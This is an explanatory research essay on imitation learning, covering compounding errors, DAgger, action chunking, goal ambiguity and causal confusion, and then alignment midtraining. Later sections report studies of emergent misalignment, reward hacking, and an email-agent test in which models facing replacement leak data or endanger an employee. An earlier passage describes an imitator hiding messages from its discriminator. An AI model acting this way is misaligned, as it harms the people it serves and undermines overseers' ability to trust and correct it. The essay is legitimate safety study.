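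Meeting halfway restores much of the original promise, because the AI again aims to do only what the human would do. But it takes a lot of the human's time, and she has to understand the discriminator well enough to know what would fool it. The AI can also learn only what both of them can do in a similar way. In Christiano's example, if one can only walk and the other can only crawl, they share no way of moving. If the discriminator trains only against the AI's latest strategy, the two may keep cycling through the same strategies, so it should train against earlier ones as well.

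An imitator could also pass for human while doing something extra. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* considers an imitator that hides messages in its output where the discriminator can't detect them. Scoring the imitator on the log probability it gave to the human's actual answer avoids this problem, but this is the same log loss that favoured the failing robot.

### Deciding which differences matter

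The measures in the table treat the three results only as labels, so a slow success is as far from a quick one as a collapse is. If the developers recorded only whether the tower stood, the slow robot would match the person exactly. In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, jessicat (2016) proposed scoring rules that put more weight on some aspects of behaviour than on others. For example, if a person's answers are numbers, an imitator could match only their mean and spread, by sampling from a bell curve with the same mean and spread. Developers would have to choose these aspects carefully, because a bell-curve imitator of the driver with the 30-degree swerves would steer within 10 degrees of straight ahead about a quarter of the time. jessicat was also unsure how safe the approach is, since an AI that departs from the human way of doing a task may be acting dangerously.

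Developers can also set a distance between results. Suppose they set a distance of 0.2 between a slow success and a quick one, and 1 between a collapse and a success. The earth mover's distance is the smallest average distance by which a robot's results must change to match the person's. It is 0.95 for the failing robot and 0.19 for the slow one. Ke and colleagues mention this measure as a direction for future work. It gives the right answer here only because the developers already knew that speed matters less than a standing tower. In 2000, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn were studying how the choice of metric changes an imitation, using a simulated chess world in which demonstrator and imitator can have different bodies. A knight copying a queen, for instance, can reach her final square but can't follow her straight path there.

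Developers can also reward success while penalising distance from the human. Suppose the person had stacked slowly once in a thousand trials. The slow robot's KL divergence would then be about 6.5 nats, against 3.0 for the failing robot. If a standing tower earns one point, the slow robot scores higher only when the penalty is less than about 0.27 points per nat. With a larger penalty, the failing robot scores higher, and with a very small one, the robot is free to maximise reward again. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a similar dilemma for a puzzle that an AI can't solve the way a human would, and suggests that some sort of compromise may be necessary.

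More recently, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, studied imitation when the environment responds differently in use than it did in training. A slower robot arm is arguably one such change, since the same command has a different effect. Ordinary behavioural cloning has to act in every situation, even where its demonstrations are uninformative, but their imitator can stop when it cannot act reliably. A robot that stops leaves the blocks unstacked, but its owner then knows that she has to stack them herself. The drawbacks of stopping depend on the task. The manager's software can hand a strange invitation back to her, whereas a racing car approaching an obstacle may have no time to stop.

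## How small copying errors grow over many steps

When a person or program driving a racing car steers slightly wrong, the view of the road changes, and the next decision has to start from there. By contrast, a program that labels photographs can get one wrong without affecting the next.

Pomerleau described this problem around 1990 in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, when he was training a neural network, ALVINN, to steer a converted Chevrolet van. A person drove the van for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour while the network learned to match her steering to the camera's images. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so her examples never show how to steer back from the edge. If the network later drifted to one side while driving, it would be in a situation that the examples didn't cover.

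Pomerleau solved this by making the missing examples artificially. His software created 14 extra versions of each image, shifted sideways by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, so that the van seemed to be out of position. He then calculated how to steer from each position to the point the driver had been heading for. With this training, ALVINN drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. The method worked because simple geometry gives the right way to steer back, but there is no such formula for what a manager would do after her software had promised the same hour to three clients.

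### What one mistake can cost

Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the total penalty for such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the exemplar always takes the same action in the same situation. In the situations the exemplar meets, the imitator chooses a different action at an average rate of $\varepsilon$ per step.

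Until its first error, the imitator is exactly where the exemplar would be. The chance that it has erred by any given step is therefore at most the sum of its error rates over the whole task, which is $T\varepsilon$. After an error we assume the worst, that every remaining step costs 1. The expected extra cost of each step is then at most $T\varepsilon$, and over $T$ steps

$$\text{extra cost} \le \min\{T,\ T^2\varepsilon\}.$$

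*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square with a simple case, in which the error rate is the same at every step and the imitator never gets back on track. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and it costs that step and all the later ones, which is $T-t+1$ steps. The expected cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) = T-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\right)}{\varepsilon}.$$

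If a copy has a 0.001 chance of error at each of 100 steps, and its first error makes every later step wrong too, it has a $0.999^{100}$, or about 0.9048, chance of making no errors. On average it gets 95.11 steps right and about 4.9 wrong. If each error affected only its own step, the average would be 0.1 wrong steps.

| Steps, at an error rate of 0.001 | Each error costs one step | First error costs all remaining steps | Upper bound |
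|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

The bound for 100 steps is about twice the average number of steps lost in the simple case because $\varepsilon$ is only an average, and the errors may all come early. An imitator that goes wrong at the first step in one run out of ten, and makes no other errors, also has an average error rate of 0.001. It loses all 100 steps in a tenth of its runs, or 10 steps per run on average.

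### Asking the exemplar what she would do now

If the records lack the situations that the imitator gets into, developers can collect them. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, describe the standard way to do this, called DAgger (short for data aggregation). For the van, it would work like this:

1. Train the network on the driver's own records.
2. Let the network steer, and save the images it meets, including those from when it drifts.
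3. Ask the driver how she would steer in each of those images.
4. Add her answers to the earlier records, retrain on all of them, and return to step 2.

After a few rounds, the records cover the situations that the imitator reaches. Developers can then measure $\varepsilon$ in those situations, and the expected number of errors is $T\varepsilon$. If the exemplar would lose five steps correcting any single error, the expected total loss is about $5T\varepsilon$ steps. In the 100-step example, that is 0.5 steps, compared with 4.9 without recovery.

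DAgger requires a lot from the exemplar. She has to be available throughout training, which rules out most of the people who wrote a language model's training text. She also has to judge situations she would never have got into, often from a recording, without feeling how the van responds. In a related proposal, the imitator asks for help only when it is uncertain. The imitator also needs somewhere safe to make mistakes, and some errors can't be corrected. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the $T^2$ growth, even if it interacts with the task during training.

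### When a longer task needs no more demonstrations

In 2024, however, Foster and colleagues showed that under certain assumptions, behavioural cloning with log loss needs no more demonstrated runs for a long task than for a short one.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose training has to choose among 1,000 deterministic policies, one of which is the exemplar's own. A policy that contradicts any record has infinite log loss, so training chooses one that agrees with all the records. If a policy differs from the exemplar at some step in more than 1.2% of runs, its chance of agreeing with 1,000 recorded runs is less than $0.988^{1000}$, or about 6 in a million. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that any such policy agrees with all the records is below 1%. The chosen policy therefore almost certainly matches the exemplar from start to finish in at least 98.8% of runs, regardless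 of how many steps a run has.

This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed. A longer run contains more demonstrations, so the same number of runs gives a lower error rate per step.

The example assumes that the exemplar's policy is among the candidates and that a single policy is used at every step. If training had to choose a separate rule from 1,000 options at each of 100 steps, there would be $1000^{100}$ candidates, and the same argument would not rule out a chosen policy that departs from the exemplar in about half of all runs. The example also assumes that the total loss from a failed run stays the same as the task gets longer, as it does when all that matters is whether the robot finished the job. If every lost step counts, the expected loss still grows in proportion to $T$. An exemplar who acts partly at random takes more records to learn,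 because a single record no longer rules a candidate out.

### When no available policy matches the exemplar

The assumption that the learner can represent the exemplar's policy often fails. The robot that needed ten seconds to stack blocks could not follow a three-second policy, however many demonstrations it had. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the error that remains in such cases misspecification error, and distinguishes it from the error caused by too few demonstrations, which more demonstrations reduce. Neither a better algorithm nor more computing power reduces misspecification error.

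If the model is misspecified, so that no available policy matches the demonstrator exactly, the per-step error rate $\varepsilon$ has a floor. If the best available policy still errs once in 1,000 steps, 63% of 1,000-step runs will contain an error, and millions of demonstrations won't lower that figure. The quadratic growth can then return, because the error rate no longer falls as the runs get longer. For long tasks with plenty of demonstrations, misspecification is therefore a more worrying cause of compounding than a shortage of data.

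Misspecification often arises because the exemplar has information the imitator lacks. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *To Distill or Decide?* with a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. The exemplar received the full state of the simulation, while the imitator normally received only the last three images. The researchers measured how far the imitator was from certainty about the true state at each step, and proved that its loss is at most twice the sum of these uncertainties. For example, if the imitator could identify the state with 99.9% certainty at each of 100 steps, its loss would be at most 2 × 100 × 0.001, or a fifth of the greatest possible reward.

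Song and colleagues found that imitation was competitive with reinforcement learning from images when the simulated body responded predictably, but became less so as they added random noise to its motors. An expert trained with extra motor noise was sometimes better to copy than one trained for the actual conditions, so the expert that performs best isn't always the best one to copy.

Developers can also let the imitator practise, using inverse reinforcement learning to score its attempts. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* discusses starting this practice from situations in the expert's records instead of from the beginning of the task. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and gives no sign of success until the end. There are about a million possible sequences to search. If the learner first starts one step from the end, then two, and so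 on, it has to find only one new choice each time. Unlike DAgger, this method needs no further answers from the expert, but the system is no longer purely an imitator.

### Small errors in continuous movements

A robot's movements are continuous, so almost every one of them is slightly wrong, unlike the actions discussed so far, which were either right or wrong. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that these small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in an environment that is stable by itself.

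For example, a cart might run on a track that halves its distance from the centre line at each step. The exemplar leaves the cart alone, so her records show it on the line with no steering, and the imitator learns this perfectly. But the records don't show what to do off the line, so the imitator might steer outwards there by 0.6 times the distance. The distance would then be multiplied by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 at every step. If something knocked the cart one millimetre off the line, it would be about 14 metres away after 100 steps, since $1.1^{100} \approx 13{,}800$. The track and the exemplar's driving are both stable, so the instability comes from the way the imitator responds to small errors.

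*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions for this result. In stable environments, it applies to training methods that produce smooth policies that respond only to the current situation, with any randomness independent of that situation. If the environment may be unstable without the exemplar's corrections, it applies to every method that learns only from her ordinary records. Both results concern the worst case, so they show that some tasks behave this way but not that a typical robot task does.

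Better records of the expert's demonstrations can solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations, so that the records show how she brings the system back on course. They prove that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially without consulting her again after training starts. In their tests with a simulated running animal, enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that kept consulting the expert.

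### Committing to several actions at once

Robot developers commonly use another remedy, called action chunking. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation, and the robot carries out several of them before it looks again. If the imitator on the track looked only every fifth step and held its steering constant in between, its distance from the line would grow by a factor of about 1.19 every five steps. After 100 steps the cart would be 35 millimetres from the line instead of 14 metres, because the policy would react wrongly less often. Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking prevents exponential growth of the error when the environment is stable by itself.

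Two groups tested in 2026 whether this is why chunking works in practice. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunking with a policy that decides at every step but uses an image from several steps earlier. If chunking helps because the robot makes fewer decisions, this delayed policy should gain nothing. They trained policies on human demonstrations and measured how often each completed its task in simulation. Libero-90 is a set of 90 tasks with 50 demonstrations each, and the other rows are single tasks from a benchmark called Robomimic.

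| Task | Current image, one action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy did better than chunking, so making fewer decisions can't be the main explanation there. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older image helps because it comes from before the robot's latest errors, and so looks more like the demonstrations. In their worst case, an ordinary policy's error grows by a factor of $2^T$ over $T$ steps, or about a million for 20 steps. If the policy uses chunks or delays of $k$ steps and predicts accurately that far ahead, the factor is at most about $(k+1)^{T/k}$, or 121 for 20 steps and $k = 10$.

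A fixed delay wasn't enough on the Robomimic tasks, but choosing the delay at random at each step recovered most of the difference. Lazzati and colleagues think this works because predictions from images of different ages have different errors, like the judgments of committee members. Random delays matched or beat chunking on three tasks with a real robot arm, with 50 attempts per method.

Zeng and colleagues give more weight to another cause, human demonstrators' use of memory. In one of the Libero tasks, the demonstrator paused after reaching a drawer handle and then pulled. Suppose she always waits 16 steps. The picture hardly changes while she waits, so a policy that receives only the latest images has no information about how long it has waited. It minimises log loss by pulling with probability 1/17 at every step. It will pull within the first four steps 22% of the time, perhaps before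 it has a proper grip, and will still be waiting after 48 steps about 5% of the time. This is misspecification again, since no policy without memory can match the exemplar. Committing to a whole sequence of actions helps because the robot no longer makes the same decision anew at every step.

To test this, Zeng and colleagues wrote a program that picked up a simulated table leg and screwed it into a table top, choosing each action using only information the imitator could also observe. They made a second version with pauses, repeated alignment movements and a hidden plan. The imitators received two frames and predicted 15 actions. Those trained on the first version did best when they carried out one action before looking again, while those trained on the second, like those trained on human demonstrations, did best when they carried out several actions. On three other tasks, one action at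 a time again worked best when the human demonstrator was replaced with one that needed no memory.

They also tried to reduce compounding errors directly. In one experiment they used a form of DAgger in which someone marks the moment when a failed attempt needed help, and the expert demonstrates from there. Three rounds of 40 corrections each fixed basic failures such as missed insertions. For imitators of the program with pauses, the corrections didn't stop the endless realigning or change how many actions it was best to carry out at a time, probably because the corrections contained pauses too. They also varied the number of demonstrations. With 100, even the imitator of the program without pauses did best when it carried out four actions at a time. With 200 or more, this advantage disappeared.

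The last result may explain part of a disagreement between the groups. On Libero-90, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much a task's demonstrator relied on earlier events and how much chunking helped. They had 50 demonstrations per task, and Zeng and colleagues found that compounding errors matter most when there are few demonstrations. With more data, the copy's lack of the demonstrator's memory seems to become the larger problem. This explanation is tentative because Zeng and colleagues varied the amount of data and the corrections on only one task.

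If missing memory is the problem, a longer history should help. Zeng and colleagues tested this on a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle. With two frames of history, the robot succeeded in 50% of trials when it carried out two actions at a time and 75% when it carried out eight. With eight frames, the order reversed, to 90% and 60%. Twelve frames did worse than eight when the robot carried out the fewest actions at a time, probably because a longer history takes more data to learn from. Each setting had only 20 trials, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a second task, sliding a slip of paper into a small bag, showed the same reversal.

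### Agents that work in text

A language agent may take hundreds of steps on a task, writing text, running commands and reading the results. Its actions are discrete tokens, so the proofs about continuous movement don't apply directly. Zhang and colleagues contrast the two settings, citing Foster and colleagues' result that errors in discrete settings, such as language modelling, grow polynomially or not at all. The agent can also see its earlier steps, unless the record grows too long, so it can tell how long it has been waiting.

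Some of the assumptions behind the 2024 result seem reasonable for such an agent. The same network produces every token, and when a user judges a task only by whether it succeeded, the penalty for failure is limited. The assumption that some available policy matches the exemplar is much less secure. People who write reports look things up, remember conversations and know what their employer wants, and often little of this appears in the text. A model trained on their reports may therefore never get below a certain error rate, however many reports are in its training data.

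How much harm an error does depends on whether the agent can undo it. The agent may need two steps to reverse a wrong edit to a file, but it can't recall an email sent to the wrong client. When the agent is a base model, its errors could multiply even if it copied its exemplars perfectly. A document that already contains mistakes is more likely to come from a careless writer, so an accurate predictor should predict more mistakes. RL may reduce this effect because the agent practises in situations that its own actions have produced, as in DAgger, although it learns from a score instead of the exemplar's answers.

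The chunking experiments all used real or simulated robots, so they don't show how large any of these effects is for a language agent. Researchers could measure how often an agent errs on the fifty-first step of a task, first after giving it a person's record of the first fifty steps, and again after letting it take those steps itself. If it errs more often after its own steps, its errors are compounding. If the rates are the same, long tasks are harder for it only because they offer more chances to go wrong.

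## The same actions, different goals

An imitator that copied every recorded action without error could still have a different goal from its exemplar. Consider a driver who always stops at red lights. Her records contain a thousand red lights and a thousand stops, and a car trained on them stops every time too. This doesn't settle what the car's goal is, for the following reasons:

1. The records show what to do only in the situations they cover.
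2. Several goals would produce the same actions in those situations. The driver may want to obey the signal, avoid a collision or avoid a fine.
3. In other situations, these goals lead to different actions.
4. A car that matches every record could therefore have any of these goals, and what it does in a new situation depends on which one it has.

| Goal | Ordinary red light | Signal stuck on red, empty road, no camera | Green light, lorry crossing |
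|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the signal | Stops | Stays | Drives on |
| Avoid a collision | Stops | Goes when the road is clear | Stops |
| Avoid a fine | Stops | Goes | Drives on |

A real driver wants all three to some degree. An imitator may have no goal at all and only follow a rule, such as braking whenever there is a red disc overhead. The argument also applies to rules, as it did with the manager's Thursday refusals.

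Recording the driver at a broken signal would rule out some of the candidate goals. Developers can make similar recordings only for situations they think of and can safely stage. Goals that differ only in situations that never arise needn't worry anyone, so the argument matters more the further the system's use departs from its training.

### Inferring the goal from the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the driver's reward function from her actions, so it faces this ambiguity directly. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem in 2000, in one of the first papers on the method. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than another. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains that the early algorithms looked for the reward function under which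 the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which excludes the zero reward. But if stopping at a red light beats driving on by the same margin whether the driver's goal is to obey signals or to avoid collisions, the algorithm can't determine which goal she has.

In 2016, Amin and Singh separated two sources of ambiguity about a person's goals. The first is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change which actions are best. The second arises when an observer has seen the person act in too few environments, and the observer can remove it by watching her in enough different ones, such as at the stuck signal. However, this works only if she always does what is best by her own standards.

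People don't, so later methods allow for mistakes. A common assumption, introduced by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, is that a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value to her:

$$P(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value to her of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. If a driver stops at 99 red lights out of 100, stopping must be worth about 4.6 (ln 99) more to her than driving on. Occasional lapses make the estimate only slightly less accurate.

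But suppose a tree hides one traffic light from the driver, though not from the camera on the car's roof, and she runs that light every morning. The formula treats repeated choices as evidence of what she wants, so it implies that she wants to run the light. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues showing that systematic mistakes like this make the inference inaccurate. To correct for them, the observer has to infer how the driver makes decisions as well as what she wants.

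### Three explanations of one driver

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever turns her goals into actions, including all her biases. Her policy is $\pi = p(R)$. They then assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what she would do in situations that nobody has recorded. At least three explanations still fit:

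- **She is rational and has goal $R$.** The reward function gives 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she picks the action with the highest reward. She wants to stop at red lights, so she stops.
- **She is perversely irrational and has goal $-R$.** Every reward changes sign, and she always picks the action with the lowest reward. She hates stopping at red lights and reliably does the opposite of what she wants.
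- **She has a fixed habit and no goal.** The reward is zero everywhere, and her planner produces the same actions whatever the reward is. Her foot goes to the brake.

Observing more of her driving cannot show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same actions in every situation. But they imply different ways to help her. An assistant that accepted the perverse explanation would try to get her through red lights, while one that accepted the habit explanation would have no reason to do anything.

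The perverse explanation is about as simple as the other two, which is surprising because most people would dismiss it as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Suppose the shortest program for the driver's policy is 10,000 bits long. Any planner and reward function that produce the policy must need at least about that many bits, because running the planner on the reward function generates the policy. Each of the three explanations can be built from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum.

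A sensible account of the driver would probably be longer. It would have to include how much she underestimates danger when she is late and how badly she judges speed at dusk, and we can't tell from her policy alone which of her actions are mistakes. If the account needed 200 more bits, and each extra bit halved an explanation's starting probability, it would start out about $10^{60}$ times less probable than the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer, but they don't prove it.

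Even if somebody found the sensible account, simplicity couldn't distinguish it from its opposite. Define $-p$ as the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what $p$ would do. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

and the reversed account costs only two minus signs.

One reply is that program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that somebody could invent a language in which the correct account of the driver is the single character "0". But to choose that language, they would already have to know the correct account. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers any language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, take little code.

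A second reply is that people solve this problem every day. Nobody who sees the driver brake concludes that she wants to crash. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation. One example would be that few people always act against their own goals. Developers could build such assumptions into a system, but people disagree about the details. Judgments of what is rational differ between cultures, and people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

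An observer could also examine the driver's brain, which the theorem doesn't cover. That would probably help tell a habit from a deliberate choice, but the observer would still need a rule for deciding which part of the brain's activity counts as the driver's goal.

Christiano's copycat avoids the problem that the theorem poses for systems that are supposed to pursue the driver's goals by other means. The three explanations predict the same actions, so a system that only reproduces her actions doesn't need to choose among them. But a copycat learns from incomplete records, so the difficulty with the stuck signal remains.

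### Braking because the brake light is on

An imitator can also match the records by relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from pictures of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking and not a reason for it.

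Counting the errors shows why training might allow this. Suppose the records contain 1,000 pictures, including ten stops at red lights that last 20 pictures each. In each picture, the dashboard light shows whether the driver was braking a moment earlier. The rule "brake if the dashboard light is on" is wrong in the first picture of each stop, when the light is still off, and in the first picture after it, when the light is still on. That is 20 errors, so the rule is right in 98% of the pictures. But a car that follows this rule on the road never brakes, because the light starts off and only braking turns it on.

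De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three video games by showing the imitator its own previous action, for instance as a small symbol in the corner of the screen. The imitators then needed many more demonstrations to do well, or never did, although the extra information ought to have been harmless. In the game Pong, the imitator that saw the symbol predicted the expert's moves on unseen records better than the one without it, but scored lower when it played.

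They also point to Wang and colleagues' driving tests in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's recent positions predicted the demonstrator's driving better on unseen records than one that didn't, but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). In the pill bottle test, a longer history helped the robot because the demonstrator relied on memory. But a history also reveals the driver's last action, and repeating that action is an easy way to predict the next one.

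The remedy is to break the link between the cue and the action. If somebody switches the dashboard light on by hand, the driver won't brake. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) writes this as

$$P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on})) = P(\text{brake}),$$

where "do" means that someone sets the light instead of merely seeing it on. An imitator that learned this probability would ignore the light.

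De Haan and colleagues turned the idea into a method. They split the picture into separate features, any of which might be a real cause of the expert's actions. With 30 features, as in Pong, there are about a billion possible sets of causes. They hid a random selection of features at each training step, so that one network learned to act on any of these sets. They then ran the network with different features hidden and used the scores to estimate which features mattered. In Pong, the network ended up relying on the ball and paddles and ignoring the symbol. On the control tasks, the method needed only tens of trial runs.

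They could also ask the expert what she would do in situations where the candidate policies disagreed. On the control tasks this took far fewer questions than DAgger, but it didn't work on the video games. The method also needs features that vary separately, and real camera images don't come already divided into such features.

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) improved cloned policies without new trials by discouraging the network from depending on misleading features. The method doesn't identify the true causes, so it makes the error less likely but doesn't show that the error is gone. Preference training has the same weakness. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes three robot tasks in which a system learned the wrong reward function even from many human comparisons.

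### Flawed code, requested and unrequested

Experiments suggest that the apparent reason for an action affects what a language model learns from it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then began to give toxic and other harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the code had flaws but the conversation presented it as educational.

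*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that misaligned answers increased about 300-fold in GPT-4o and about 10-fold in Qwen-2.5 after fine-tuning. These multiples depend heavily on how rarely the original models gave such answers, so they don't show how often the fine-tuned models gave them.

The educational version shows that the flawed code alone doesn't produce the effect. Suppose a programmer who wants to harm users plants a flaw in half of all programs, and one who wants to help them leaves a flaw by accident in 2%. One flawed program then multiplies the odds that its writer is malicious by 25, and three multiply them by more than 15,000. If a teacher has asked for flawed examples, both programmers will supply them, and the odds don't change. Training doesn't calculate odds explicitly, but Marks and colleagues also explain the result by the character that the code suggests.

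*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead treats the change as erosion of the model's earlier safety training. On this view, the model may have lost a goal without acquiring a malicious one. Both explanations predict harmful answers, so they are hard to distinguish using those answers alone.

Developers can use the effect of context deliberately through inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour the examples show, then leave it out when people use the model. The examples now fit a model that follows instructions, so training on them is less likely to teach a general tendency to misbehave. But developers have to know which behaviour to ask for, and the model may still misbehave if a user gives it the same instruction.

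Training a model beforehand on documents that present a behaviour as acceptable may not be enough to prevent emergent misalignment. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) mentions a 2026 experiment by Jose and Stastny that used such documents about reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating. The model still developed emergent misalignment once it learned to cheat.

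### One set of cheese preferences, two values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to settle the ambiguity before the model saw any demonstrations. During midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training, the model reads many synthetic documents that discuss its constitution and the reasons behind it. The developers then train it on conversations that show the desired behaviour.

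In their simplest test, Li and colleagues used conversations in which the assistant stated preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because she likes affordable things, American things, or just the taste. Li and colleagues wrote one constitution that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by a liking for American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each constitution, then gave both copies the same cheese conversations.

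The copies generalised differently. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. Li and colleagues repeated the training four times with different random starting points.

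Another test of the method measured agentic misalignment, in which a model does something unethical to protect itself or its goals. The model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The constitution for this test included Buddhist ideas about impermanence and an explanation of why a fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The conversations used for fine-tuning were short exchanges that did not resemble an email agent's work.

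| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents first, then those conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training on the documents first also gave a similar result with 10 to 60 times fewer conversations. But with up to 80,000 conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did almost as well without the documents. Both versions scored close to zero, so the test could no longer show a difference between them.

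Li and colleagues also compared a constitution of five bare rules with one that explained the same rules. After training on the bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding explanations reduced this to 2%, and adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12%.

### How well the documents hold up

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. If the documents change how a model interprets the conversations, the two together should have more effect than the sum of their separate effects. Of twelve comparisons, six showed a clear extra effect, one was marginal, and five showed none distinguishable from chance. In three of the models, the America documents had more effect without the cheese conversations than with them. This suggests that some of the change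 comes directly from reading about a value and depends little on the cheese conversations. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and had to reconstruct some of the original materials, so the individual figures are uncertain.

Their main experiment used an invented world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can follow a charter, which ranks crews by qualifications and by how little work they have had, or it can choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air on documents about one motive or the other, up to a total of 190 million tokens. They then trained each version on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's top-ranked crew was also the cheapest. In tests where the two differed, the version trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the version trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest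 crew 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive. The charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit model's from 92% to 46%. In the email-agent test, replacing 2% of the conversations with ones that went against the constitution raised Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31%. The rate was 65% without the documents, so the documents still gave considerable protection. Replacing 20% of the conversations returned the model to its original rate of about 67%, although at every proportion tested it did better than a model trained on the same conversations without the documents.

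The manager from the earlier examples mistakenly accepts one in ten clashing invitations, so examples that conflict with the ideal can easily make up more than 2% of real records. Her mistakes might do less damage than the replaced assignments did, though, because unlike those assignments, they don't all fit a single rival goal.

Later training can also weaken the documents' effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* found that the advantage from documents about values disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 stories and articles about AI systems that behave well, and another on the same number about systems that behave badly. They then trained both copies on reasoning problems in mathematics and coding. The copies still differed on questions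 close to the documents, but not consistently in realistic conversations, and their average scores were about the same in tests where they acted as agents. The documents described how AI systems behave in particular scenarios and didn't explain a constitution, so the study doesn't directly test Li and colleagues' method.

Khursheed and colleagues tested whether the reasons in a constitution survive RL that rewards breaking its rules. They wrote three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, another said only that the constitution assigned the rules, and the third derived every rule except one about cheese from America's interests. When asked why they had made a choice, the models trained on the last two gave the reason they had been taught. After RL that rewarded answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, all three models gave harmful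 answers at similar rates. The models' ability to state a reason therefore didn't show that the reason controlled their behavior, though a more convincing reason might have held up better under RL.

### Where the ambiguity goes

Like Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, the documents give a reason to favour one explanation of the same actions over another, which the demonstrations can't do. If nothing in later training contradicts the documents, they can be enough to determine how a model behaves in situations that nobody demonstrated.

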